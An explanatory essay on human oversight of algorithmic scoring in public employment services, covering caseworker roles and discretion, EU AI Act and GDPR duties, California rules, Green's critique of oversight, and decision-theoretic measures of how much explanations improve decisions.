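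People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs and can stop or change one before it does harm. People in the systemic layer look at results over many cases and can retrain the software or change the work around it. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. In an employment service, these roles might belong to a caseworker, an analyst who compares classifications across offices, and a legal officer. Each can pass problems on to the others. For example, a caseworker can't retrain a model, but she can report that it keeps misclassifying people with similar careers. Because the jobs differ so much, a working group described by Langer and colleagues suggested giving people in different oversight roles different tools.

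Gaube and colleagues also supply a template for writing all this down. One set of fields covers the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation under oversight. A matching set covers the oversight itself, including who does it, with what authority and with what technology. The template also sets out how the people involved in both the work and the oversight monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. The underlying framework adds preconditions for monitoring and intervention, such as that the relevant information reaches the overseer in time.

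Small teams of the co-authors filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case is closest to an employment service. Applicants record video interviews, and software transcribes their answers and scores their fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants and can ignore the score. A technician monitors technical benchmarks and fairness measures across groups. Compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

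Filling in the template revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a problem between two formally designated overseers, although the completed example lists three oversight roles. The example shows how the problem could arise. The technician and the compliance officers are both allowed to stop the software, but no rule requires either to do so. Suppose the technician notices that non-native speakers' scores have dropped and sends a warning. The hiring manager might assume that the technician is fixing the software, while the technician assumes that the hiring manager is now ignoring the scores. The applicants would then keep getting low scores even though everyone had reported the problem.

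The two people in the story need a rule that gives one of them the duty to act. More information would not help, since both already know about the problem. Finding such a gap on paper is useful and takes little effort. But the co-authors filled in their own template for illustrative cases, so the exercise can't show whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

### Whose values the overseer should serve

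The fourth Sterz condition requires the overseer to have fitting intentions, but it leaves open what standard those intentions should meet. It is hard to decide whether a caseworker should carry out the service's policy as faithfully as possible or use her own judgment about what is right for the client.

The case for fidelity starts with democracy, because voters elect the legislators who set the employment service's aims but do not elect caseworkers. About three-quarters of the Swiss caseworkers in the survey described earlier prioritized a goal other than the one the law put first. Clients may have benefited from some of those choices, but two people with the same record could receive different help depending on which caseworker they saw. Crootof and colleagues note that every person's circumstances are different, so an official can always find a reason for an exception. If exceptions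 become the norm, the service no longer treats like cases alike and loses the efficiency of a general rule. It may also lose accuracy if the official's judgment is worse than the algorithm's.

Political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* is the classic account of why fidelity is hard to achieve. He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make public policy, because their daily decisions add up to what citizens actually receive. Rules can't cover every situation, official goals conflict, and there is never enough time or money. If Lipsky is right, a service can guide its caseworkers' discretion but cannot abolish it. He also described the drawbacks of discretion: overloaded officials ration help, fall back on stereotypes and favour clients who are likely to succeed.

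Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues on moral grounds that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. This is the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model seems unable to do this, however good its data are, because it calculates a client's score from what happened to other people.

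This is a serious objection to leaving everything to the score, but it is weaker where a budget is fixed. If the caseworker pays for the would-be technician's course, there is less money for somebody else, whose case the caseworker has not heard. Individual justice is probably a better reason for discretion over penalties, such as stopping a person's benefits, where leniency towards one client takes little from others.

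Fidelity also has limits, because an agency's aims may be unlawful or may serve the agency better than the public, and a caseworker who never questions them does nothing to prevent that. But private resistance is a poor remedy. If she quietly moves clients out of group C because she thinks the policy is cruel, her managers see only that some clients were reclassified, and other caseworkers' clients gain nothing. An open objection at least gives someone the chance to change the rule for everyone.

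Separating judgments about facts from judgments about goals resolves part of the dispute. A caseworker who learns that a client has a job offer conditional on completing the course can serve the policy better by overriding the score, because she has information that the score didn't include. A caseworker who believes that the service should spend more on people with low chances has no such advantage over the people who set the policy. Some cases will not fit either description, and a service has to decide in advance how much discretion caseworkers have in them.

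### Blame without power

Calling someone the decision-maker also determines whom people blame when things go wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As Crootof and colleagues explain the idea, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or installed it.

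Their examples include the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. He had formal authority over the ship but lacked the knowledge to exercise it safely, because he did not know that manual mode removed safeguards and let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station was in control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

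A caseworker can be in a similar position, though her mistakes are less dramatic. An Austrian court lifted the ban on the AMS algorithm in 2020 because advisers had the final say. Employment services therefore have a legal incentive to describe their advisers as the real decision-makers, whether or not appointments are long enough for advisers to make the decision themselves. Describing them this way also means that advisers are blamed when a client complains about a wrong classification.

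According to Sterz and colleagues, a person without causal power, epistemic access and self-control is not morally responsible for the result. Crootof and colleagues similarly hold that blame may be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A service can either give caseworkers these things or place the responsibility elsewhere. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes regulation that would shift liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. Shifting all of it would probably go too far where caseworkers have real power, because they would have less reason to be careful. If both the service and the caseworker could have prevented an error, both can be responsible for it.

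### A role description for the caseworker

The following description is for an invented service that, like Austria's, sorts clients into three groups and reserves most of its expensive courses for group B. The service also aims to offer courses to women and men at equal rates.

| Part of the role | Description |
|---|---|
| Task | Interview each client, check the recorded facts, look for important facts that the model lacks, choose the group and the support, and tell the client the actual reasons. |
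| Standard | Make the decision that the service's published priorities would support if the service knew what the caseworker knows. |
| Scope of discretion | Depart from the recommendation if a recorded fact is wrong, or if a specific fact outside the model changes the client's prospects. Do not depart from it because of disagreement with the priorities, or to restore past differences between women and men. For clients whom the general rule treats unjustly, use a small hardship fund and record why. |
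| Authority | No classification takes effect until the caseworker decides, and her decision needs no manager's approval. She may postpone a decision if she lacks facts or time. |
| Escalation | Take a doubtful score to the regional specialist. Report repeated errors to the analyst, who must either suspend the model for the affected clients or record a reason for keeping it. Take objections to the priorities to the head of the service, who must reply. |
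| Responsibility | The caseworker answers for the care she takes over each decision, the analyst for patterns across offices, and the head of the service for the priorities and the choice of software. |

The scope of discretion depends on the kind of reason for an override, not on the number of overrides permitted, because even a very small quota would be enough to cancel every course for a small group. The analyst has both the power and the duty to act, which closes the gap in the hiring example. The description also makes the analyst responsible for equal rates, since no caseworker could check them from her own files.

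Under this description, the adviser who was impressed by the would-be technician's determination would have to say what it consisted of. If the client had spent the past year passing evening classes in chemistry, that would be a specific fact about her prospects, and the adviser could move her to group B. If the adviser simply felt that someone who had given up work to care for her father deserved a chance, the adviser could apply to the hardship fund. If the adviser thought that group C as a whole should get more courses, she would have to raise that with the head of the service.

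## What the law requires overseers to know and do

The organisation defines most of an overseer's role, but the law sets some minimum requirements. In the European Union, these come mainly from two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that machines make alone. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems as products and requires the makers and users of risky ones to arrange human oversight.

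### The AI Act's chain of duties

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in education, credit, employment and access to public services. The provider of such a system can exempt it by judging, before launch, that it poses no significant risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this exemption because it can cover software that only supports a human decision, which people may still rely on too much. The exemption matters less for employment services, because the Act does not allow it for listed systems that profile people, and scoring job seekers from their personal data is profiling.

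Three articles pass responsibility from the provider, which develops the system, to the deployer, which uses it, and on to the overseer.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
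| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions and appoint suitable overseers |

An employment service that commissions its own system and puts it into use under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids to interpretation. The article doesn't prescribe a method, but the aai-institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, presents explanation techniques as one way for providers to comply. The instructions go to the deployer, so a caseworker sees them only if her service passes them on.

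The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A 20% chance of work within three months does not mean that a client is unemployable.
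- Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all in a particular case.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

The Act sets a more concrete check for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. No such rule applies to a caseworker's decision about a course.

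None of the five abilities clearly includes knowing the service's goals. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An adviser who spends scarce training money in a way the service's policy was meant to prevent may endanger none of these. She arguably can't interpret a recommendation correctly without knowing the policy behind it, but the article's only examples are interpretation tools and methods. A service could probably satisfy Article 14 even if the would-be technician's adviser doesn't know why it withholds expensive courses from group C.

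Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for ensuring that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, a reprint of the 2024 text. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources. The article sets no minimum length for an appointment or a training course, so the requirement depends largely on how "necessary" is interpreted.

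### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and public services. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

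The amending regulation also softened a general duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy" and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 sets a separate training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems. The regulation also now allows deployers, exceptionally and with strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, which may help the analysts who look for patterns across offices.

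European standards bodies are writing the technical detail. Providers who follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the draft that covers human oversight as prEN 18229-1. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year.

### A duty to make people aware of a bias

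Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name one, and they see two problems with how it does so.

One criticism is that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions. But people also over-rely on machines because they are tired, overworked, poorly trained or not accountable for results, and the deployer controls most of that. For example, a software company can add warnings to every page, but it can't give a caseworker more time for each client. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26 as giving deployers a matching duty. They call this reading plausible, though the text does not state such a duty.

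The other problem is that bias is hard to prove. A caseworker who accepts one wrong recommendation may have trusted the software too much, or she may have thought hard and reached the same wrong answer. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and re-running them as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and check the time stamps on their decisions. It would be easy to criticise a caseworker who approved 40 files in ten minutes, but harder to criticise one who spent ten minutes on each file and agreed with the software every time.

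A provider worried about fines may also design a system that encourages overseers to reject too many outputs. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the tendency people sometimes have to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. That preference is defensible, but clients are worse off when an overseer wrongly rejects a recommendation that would have helped them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures change as the evidence does.

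### The provider's fairness measure or discrimination law

An overseer who looks for unfair results needs to know what counts as unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss the example of a provider that sells software for choosing job interview candidates. The provider chooses to measure fairness by whether each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's rate, and it states that the software should meet this threshold.

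If ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews, the interview rates are 30% and 40%. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. But one more interview for a woman would make the rates equal, so the overseer or her supervisor may reasonably decide that the small shortlist was fair. With a thousand applicants of each sex, the same rates would be very hard to attribute to chance.

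Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer is not bound by the provider's measure. Article 14 requires oversight to protect fundamental rights, so she has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead. That law does not provide another numerical measure, because courts have relied less on statistics than on context and their own intuition about what is discriminatory.

Their answer seems right, because otherwise a company could decide its customers' legal duties by choosing a convenient threshold. The provider's measure is still useful as a warning. A ratio of 75% is a reason to look more closely, but even a ratio of 85% doesn't prove that the software treats women lawfully.

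A public service's own policy may set a third standard. Suppose the service wants to offer courses to women and men at equal rates, and the software recommends them for 24% of women and 30% of men. This meets the provider's 80% threshold, because 24 is 80% of 30, but not the service's aim. An overseer who knows only that the system "meets its fairness threshold" would see no reason to report the difference. Discrimination law takes priority over both the provider's measure and the service's policy, but few caseworkers can apply case law while handling cases. The service's lawyers therefore need to work out in advance what the law permits and tell caseworkers which differences to report.

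### When a person's involvement does not count

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It covers simple programmed rules as well as AI. While the AI Act requires organisations to provide oversight for high-risk systems, a person's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22's restriction, which gives organisations a reason to add a person with as little effort as possible.

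Guidance from European regulators requires human involvement in algorithmic decisions to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must weigh the algorithm's output alongside all other relevant information.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in the AMS case that a score can count as an automated decision if it decisively shapes the outcome. It relied on the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. For example, an organisation might train its advisers well, warn them about automation bias and let them override the score, but the score might still determine the outcome in nearly every case.

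A service that wants to rely on its advisers' involvement therefore needs evidence of what they do with the score, beyond how often they agree with it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, but that figure, like a count of overrides, doesn't show how good their judgment was.

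In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Caseworkers who have to provide such explanations need to know how the score led to the result, which is more than they need to know to accept or reject a recommendation.

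### What the European Data Protection Supervisor adds

The EDPS paper gives more practical detail than either law, though it offers no legal interpretation. When overseers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and to plan their safeguards accordingly.

The paper also specifies what training should cover. Overseers should learn how the system works and where it is weak, study examples of its failures, and practise the actions and tools available to them. They should know the objective of their own task, including whether to watch more carefully for false alarms or for missed cases. Where no objectively right answer exists, they need criteria for what makes a decision good. These criteria are the part of the training that comes closest to teaching a caseworker the service's values. A caseworker deciding whether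 a particular client should get an expensive course needs them, because an instruction to use their judgment doesn't explain what would make the decision a good one.

Overseers may have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so, as happened in Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined their support. Advisers could formally override the result. According to the EDPS, however, advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If the AI Act had applied, the software might have met Article 14 because it allowed overrides, while the service failed Article 26.

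### California's definitions

The rules on automated decisions in California's privacy regulations, like Article 22, do not apply if a person is sufficiently involved. Businesses must comply with them from January 2027, but public agencies are not covered. The rules concern significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The regulations define sufficient human involvement in three parts, which makes them easier to compare with the European rules.

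| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must check | What the reviewer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | The system's operation, for anomalies and unexpected performance | Any output, and whether the system keeps running |
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | Enough to assess the case competently | All the relevant information, including the output | The decision |
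| California's privacy regulations | How to interpret the output and use it in the decision | The output and any other relevant information | The decision, on the basis of that analysis |

The Californian definition requires a person to actually do the review, whereas Article 14 requires the system to be designed to make review possible. A manager who could read the applicants' files but never does would not meet the Californian test.

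California's SB 947, from September 2026, also limits the software by barring outputs that a reviewer cannot independently verify. The other rules set out what the reviewer of a given system must learn, but this one makes some outputs unusable however well the reviewer is trained. Which outputs it bars depends on what counts as verification. A caseworker can check that a client left her last job two years ago, but not that the client's chance of finding work is 20%, because the client will either find work or not, and either result is compatible with 20%. A strict reading would therefore exclude most individual risk scores, while a looser one would only require that the reviewer can confirm the facts and follow the reasoning from them to the score.

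### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) rejects the assumption behind all these rules, that people can oversee algorithms effectively if the conditions are right. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

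Green first objects that the evidence doesn't support any of the three approaches. People tend to follow wrong recommendations and override right ones, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. In his view, explanations don't make the policies work, because in several experiments they failed to improve people's use of predictions or increased their trust in wrong ones. He also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting algorithms because they predict better than their staff, then asking the same staff to judge the quality of the predictions.

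Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has a purpose only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. The court relied on judges' discretion instead of deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

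Oversight also helps leaders take credit and avoid blame. Green's examples include the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a "second opinion" when criticised. In Detroit, after police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

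This second objection would apply even if overseers were perfect. If a system's purpose is unjust, overseers who correct all its errors make it serve that purpose better and leave its critics with fewer faults to cite.

### Institutional oversight, and replies to Green

Green would require agencies to justify a system before they use it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, he would base the algorithm's role on how trustworthy it is given the stakes and how much discretion the decision requires.

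| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Before having people and algorithms work together, the agency would test the combination, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and it would keep monitoring it after launch. It would publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

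Choosing support for job seekers takes a good deal of discretion, so an employment service would belong in the right-hand column. Even if the algorithm were trustworthy, the service would need evidence that it improves caseworkers' decisions. The Swiss experiment would not have provided that evidence, because access to predictions made no significant difference to caseworkers' choices.

One reply to Green is that he judges oversight mainly by whether people correct errors. Caseworkers may also be there to hear clients out or give reasons, and poor results at spotting errors are little evidence of how well they do either. Another reply is that oversight can improve, which Green accepts. He cites promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He also reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an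 algorithm's errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", oversight measures must be judged by whether they work. If courts agree, a provider could not satisfy the law with a warning that everyone ignores. This would meet part of Green's first objection, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to test overseers and system together before launch, and it doesn't require a public vote.

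The EDPS paper describes a proposal by Laux that keeps human overseers but assumes they will sometimes fail. This "institutionalised distrust" includes written justification for using the system, limited terms for people in supervisory roles, decisions by more than one person, narrow mandates, access to the courts, and publication of test results on how well the oversight works. Much of this overlaps with Green's scheme, and Laux and Green differ mainly on how much organisations should expect from overseers.

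Green's argument is strongest against laws that accept a human reviewer as sufficient protection without requiring evidence that the review works. It is much weaker against oversight that an organisation has tested, which his proposal allows. Institutional review also has limits, since an agency can write a persuasive report about a bad system and a council can approve it. But the council can at least refuse the system or demand different priorities, which a caseworker cannot do by reviewing her own files.

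## When an explanation can improve a decision

Green cites experiments in which explanations failed to improve people's decisions. Either those explanations contained useful information that people didn't use, or they contained none. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to tell which. It uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, and judges an explanation only by how much it improves decisions, not by whether people like it or feel that they understand the model better.

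### The value of information

The framework describes a decision in four parts:

- The actions are the choices open to the person, such as paying for a course or refusing it.
- The states are the possible facts that matter but that nobody knows yet, such as whether the client would gain from the course.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. In the simplest case, a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.
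- The signal is whatever the person sees before choosing, which may include the client's features, the prediction and an explanation.

Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The value of a signal V is what this reasoner gains by seeing it:

value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

R(V) is the reasoner's average utility with the signal. R(∅) is the average utility of a reasoner who knows only the overall frequencies and so has to treat everyone alike.

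Suppose that 40 of 100 job seekers would gain from a laboratory course and 60 would not. Without further information, the best policy is to refuse everyone, which is right 60 times, so R(∅) is 0.60. The service then learns which clients have a science qualification. Of the 50 who do, 35 would gain from the course, and of the 50 who don't, only 5 would. Paying for the first group and refusing the second is right 35 + 45 = 80 times, so the value of knowing about the qualification is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

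The 0.80 is also the best average any adviser can achieve if she knows only whether clients have the qualification, however good her training or software.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

Now suppose a model uses the qualification to predict a 70% chance of gaining for one group and 10% for the other. A feature attribution method such as SHAP would explain a 70% prediction by showing that the qualification raised it. The ideal reasoner already knew about the qualification and what it implied, so the number of right decisions stays at 80 with the explanation.

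Guo and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that an explanation computed only from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both.

To see why, suppose we sort the clients' files into piles so that everyone in a pile has the same features and prediction. Everyone in a pile then has the same explanation too, so adding it to the files can't split a pile. The share of clients in each pile who would gain stays the same, and so does the best action for them. The reasoner's average score therefore can't rise, and it can't fall because the reasoner can ignore the explanation. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that two signals are equally useful if each can be worked out from the other without knowing the state.

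The same argument applies to the prediction itself. A reasoner who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from its output.

The result assumes that the overseer can see the features, so an adviser who saw only the label "group B" could still learn something from a list of the factors behind the label. The result also covers only explanations computed from the client's features and prediction, so it doesn't apply to a note about what the service is trying to achieve.

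An explanation of a prediction can help someone who already has the features only by making up for what she fails to work out from them. Almost everyone misses something. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In standard information theory, the message contains as much information as the original text, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decode it. A person can do far more with the decoded text, so in the paper's terms, computation can create usable information. A client's file is much easier to read than an encrypted message, but an adviser with ten recorded facts and a few minutes is also unlikely to work out everything they jointly imply.

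Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect reasoner, who need different help. One takes in only a blurred version of the features, like an adviser who skims the file and misses the qualification. A chart could point her to it. Another judges the chances correctly but chooses erratically, perhaps because she is rushed. She could compare the factors in the chart with her own sense of what matters, and follow the prediction if she decides it is sound. A third does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome. A new adviser like this has nothing to check the chart against, so she needs a direct statement, such as how likely the prediction is to be correct.

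### Three measures of an explanation's value

Before testing an explanation on people, a researcher can work out how much it could help. Suppose an adviser without explanations pays for 40 of the 100 courses, 25 of them correctly, and refuses the other 60, 45 of them correctly. She makes 70 correct decisions, compared with 74 when she has explanations.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
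| Theoretical value | What an ideal reasoner gains from the features, compared with knowing only the overall frequencies | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Human-complementary value | How much better an ideal reasoner does with the features than with only the person's unaided decisions | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Behavioural value | How much better people actually decide when they get the explanation | 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04 |

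The theoretical value doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is close to zero, the features are of little help in identifying which clients would gain, and no explanation of a prediction based on them will change that. If the adviser also knows things that the database lacks, the upper limit is higher, and Guo and colleagues estimate it by giving the ideal reasoner the adviser's decisions as well as the features.

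The human-complementary value measures the information in a person's decisions, not their quality. A low value therefore doesn't prove that an adviser has little room to improve. Her decisions could be nearly always wrong, and an ideal reasoner who noticed this would do very well by reversing them.

Measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment, ideally one that assigns explanations at random. The value is negative if explanations make decisions worse. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people start out worse than someone who knows only the overall frequencies. An adviser who pays for every course is right 40 times out of 100, so an explanation that raised this to 80 would have a behavioural value of 0.40. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the overall frequencies might have helped. Here, an adviser who learned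 that most clients don't gain could have been right 60 times by refusing everyone.

### The framework applied to X-rays and other tasks

Guo and colleagues demonstrate the framework on hospital records that include chest X-rays. The state is whether the patient has a heart problem, as judged from two blood tests, and the action is whether to do a biopsy, an invasive procedure. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the heart problem and 0 otherwise, and not doing one always scores 0.5. The features had a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly 25% of the score the ideal reasoner could reach without them, so explanations had some potential to improve the decision.

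They then generated four explanations of a model's predictions: LIME, SHAP, a similar patient with the same prediction, and a similar patient with a different prediction. Without the features, each explanation was worth much less than 0.12 to the ideal reasoner, though the similar patients were worth more than LIME or SHAP. The features' human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions contained almost none of the useful information in the features. Adding an explanation to those decisions helped little. On these figures, an explanation would have to help mainly by letting a doctor see more in the X-ray.

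However, Guo and colleagues simulated the "human decisions" by applying a rule to the findings in radiologists' reports. A doctor's own decisions might contain much more information than the rule extracted, in which case the human-complementary value would be lower. The demonstration also could not measure behavioural value, because nobody in it saw an explanation.

Guo and colleagues calculated behavioural values for two earlier experiments with people. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, which suggests that much of the gain came from something other than the content of the explanation. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations raised or lowered their accuracy by no more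 than 2 points. Those explanations contained almost no information beyond what was already in the participants' own decisions. The framework could have predicted this failure, although Guo and colleagues applied it only after the experiment.

An explanation designed to show people what they miss may work better. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to estimate house prices and highlighted the features that gave the model information people had missed. This reduced the average error by 6.94 percentage points, compared with 5.88 for SHAP alone and 5.96 for no explanation. The experimenters disguised two of the six features to make sure people would miss something, so the result shows the method can work, but not how often it would.

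### Following a recommendation and responding to it

The behavioural value measures how much decisions improve, but not whether the improvement comes from people following the software or departing from it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, divide the result of a recommendation system into two parts. The triage effect is the result if people followed every recommendation and, where the system made none, decided as they would have without it. The response effect is the gain or loss from what people do instead. In the earlier example, algorithm 1 had a triage effect of 85% and no response effect, while algorithm 2 had a triage effect of 83% and a response effect of five percentage points.

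Explaining a recommendation doesn't change it, so an explanation can improve a decision only through the response effect. It might help an adviser notice a wrong recommendation, or persuade her not to override a right one.

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes people toward the opposite decision. Under this assumption, a recommendation matters only when it changes a decision. If an adviser would have refused a client anyway, a recommendation to refuse achieves nothing, even if it is correct. A designer therefore needs to know which cases people get wrong and whether they would follow a recommendation in those cases.

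They tested this with 1,083 people who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. The participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. A chart showed participants which combinations of job and personality type made an applicant good, and that all engineering applicants were good. A "predictive" algorithm recommended the decision that was most often right for each personality type. A "complementary" algorithm did the same but left engineering applicants out of its calculation, on the assumption that people wouldn't need help with them.

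People were right 69.5% of the time on their own, 76.2% with the predictive algorithm and 81.6% with the complementary one. No algorithm could have exceeded 76% by itself, so participants must have gained at least five points by departing from the complementary algorithm's advice. They frequently and correctly overrode it for engineers.

A more elaborate version of the complementary algorithm made no recommendation for some personality types. An ideal reasoner using it would have been right 96% of the time, but the participants were right 80.1% of the time, no better than with the simpler version. Advice that could in theory lead to better decisions may not do so if people find it harder to use.

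The participants also had advantages that caseworkers lack. They knew everything that made an applicant good, had an explanation of their algorithm, and received a bonus for correct decisions. The model allows for people whose goals differ from the designer's, but the participants had little reason to pursue a different goal.

### When the goal is unknown or disputed

An adviser may not know the utility that the ideal reasoner knows. The example of the 100 job seekers counted right decisions, which treats a wasted course as just as bad as a missed opportunity. Suppose the service believes that helping one client is worth the price of 12 courses. It should then also pay for courses for the 50 clients without a science qualification. Five of them would gain, a benefit worth 60 courses for the price of 50. An adviser who tries to maximise right decisions would refuse all 50 and lose the service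 the equivalent of 10 courses.

This adviser has made no mistake about the facts, and even a perfect explanation of the 10% prediction would give her no reason to change her decision, but a sentence about the service's priorities would. Proposition 1 doesn't apply to that sentence, because nobody could compute it from a client's features and prediction. If the service's priorities counted as part of the unknown state, information about them could have value even for an ideal reasoner.

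An evaluator may also not know which utility to use. Doctors, for instance, may regard a missed disease as worse in a younger patient than in an older one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the value of information for every possible threshold for acting and take the lowest result. This method is very cautious. Knowing about the science qualification is useful only if the service's threshold for paying lies between a 10% and a 70% chance of gaining. With a lower threshold the service would pay for everyone, and with a higher one it would pay for nobody. The lowest value is therefore zero, even though knowing about the qualification can raise the number of right decisions from 60 to 80.

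The approach is more useful for comparing two explanations, because one may be at least as good as the other at every threshold. But the calculation for each threshold still assumes the reasoner knows that threshold.

Some goals can't be expressed as a score for each case. For example, whether women and men receive courses at equal rates depends on all the decisions together. An analyst could treat a whole year's decisions as one action, but no single adviser makes all of those decisions.

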